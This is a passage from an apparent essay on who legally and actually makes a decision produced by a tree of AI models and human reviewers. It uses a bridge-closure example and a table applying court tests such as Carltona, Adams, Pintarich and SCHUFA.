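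A council employee would probably be meaningfully involved in the permit decision if they read the application and had the power to depart from the both-yes rule, but probably not if they could only apply that rule to the models' replies. A tree with people at the lower nodes is harder to classify. Worker A may think carefully about whether an applicant's van is too heavy without knowing that a permit is at stake, and it is unclear whether that counts as being involved in "taking" the decision.

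### Whom each test would name

The table applies the tests to the bridge tree by analogy. Except where it mentions a minister, it assumes that the council has the power to close the bridge and that its notice repeats the overseer's recommendation. The last column relates each test to the nearest of the four senses of "whose decision".

| Test | Whom it would name | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever decides must consider the evidence (US, 1936) | Nobody, unless the council considers what is in the report and on the map | Origin and adoption together |
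| An official's act is the minister's (Carltona, 1943) | The minister, if the power is a minister's and the overseer works in the ministry | Answerability |
| Some powers require a personal decision (Adams, 2020) | Only the minister, and nobody if the minister did not consider the closure | Adoption |
| A decision needs a conclusion and an outward act (Pintarich majority, 2018) | The council if it considered the closure, nobody if software posted the notice | Adoption |
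| An authorised act that looks like a decision is one (Pintarich dissent, 2018) | The council, even if software posted the notice | Answerability |
| A result that others strongly rely on is the decision (SCHUFA, 2023) | Whoever runs the tree, if the council nearly always follows it | Control |
| Meaningful human involvement (UK, 2025) | Nobody in particular, since the test only sorts automated decisions from human ones | Control |

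Courts applying these tests would not name the worker who read the inspection report as the person who closed the bridge, and they would name the designer only if the designer also runs the tree. This is partly because courts need to identify someone whom a person can challenge, and who can give reasons or put the matter right. The EU court was explicit about this when it worried about a gap in protection. Naming someone for this purpose deals with much of the practical harm of a responsibility void, but it does not establish who, if anyone, thought the question through.

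The person who legally made a decision may not be the person who actually considered it. Under Carltona, a minister who was asleep when an official requisitioned a factory still made the decision in law. Adams's detention, however, was invalid because a junior minister had considered it, perhaps with great care, when someone else should have. Even the 1941 ruling, from the line of cases most concerned with whether an official had really considered the evidence, relied partly on an assumption about the character of Cabinet officers. That assumption has not been justified for an overseer who reads ten replies about curved spacetime in a day.

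The cases also come from three legal systems and the EU, and in most of them the judges were interpreting a particular statute. The US Secretary had to hear the evidence because Congress had required a full hearing, and Carltona depends on ministers being responsible for their departments. A research group that runs a tree to answer a physics question has no such statute or minister. If the shopkeeper sued over the bridge, the council's lawyer could accept that the closure was the council's decision, and the case could go ahead. The shopkeeper would still have to ask the councillors to learn whether any of them had weighed the ambulances against the risk of collapse.
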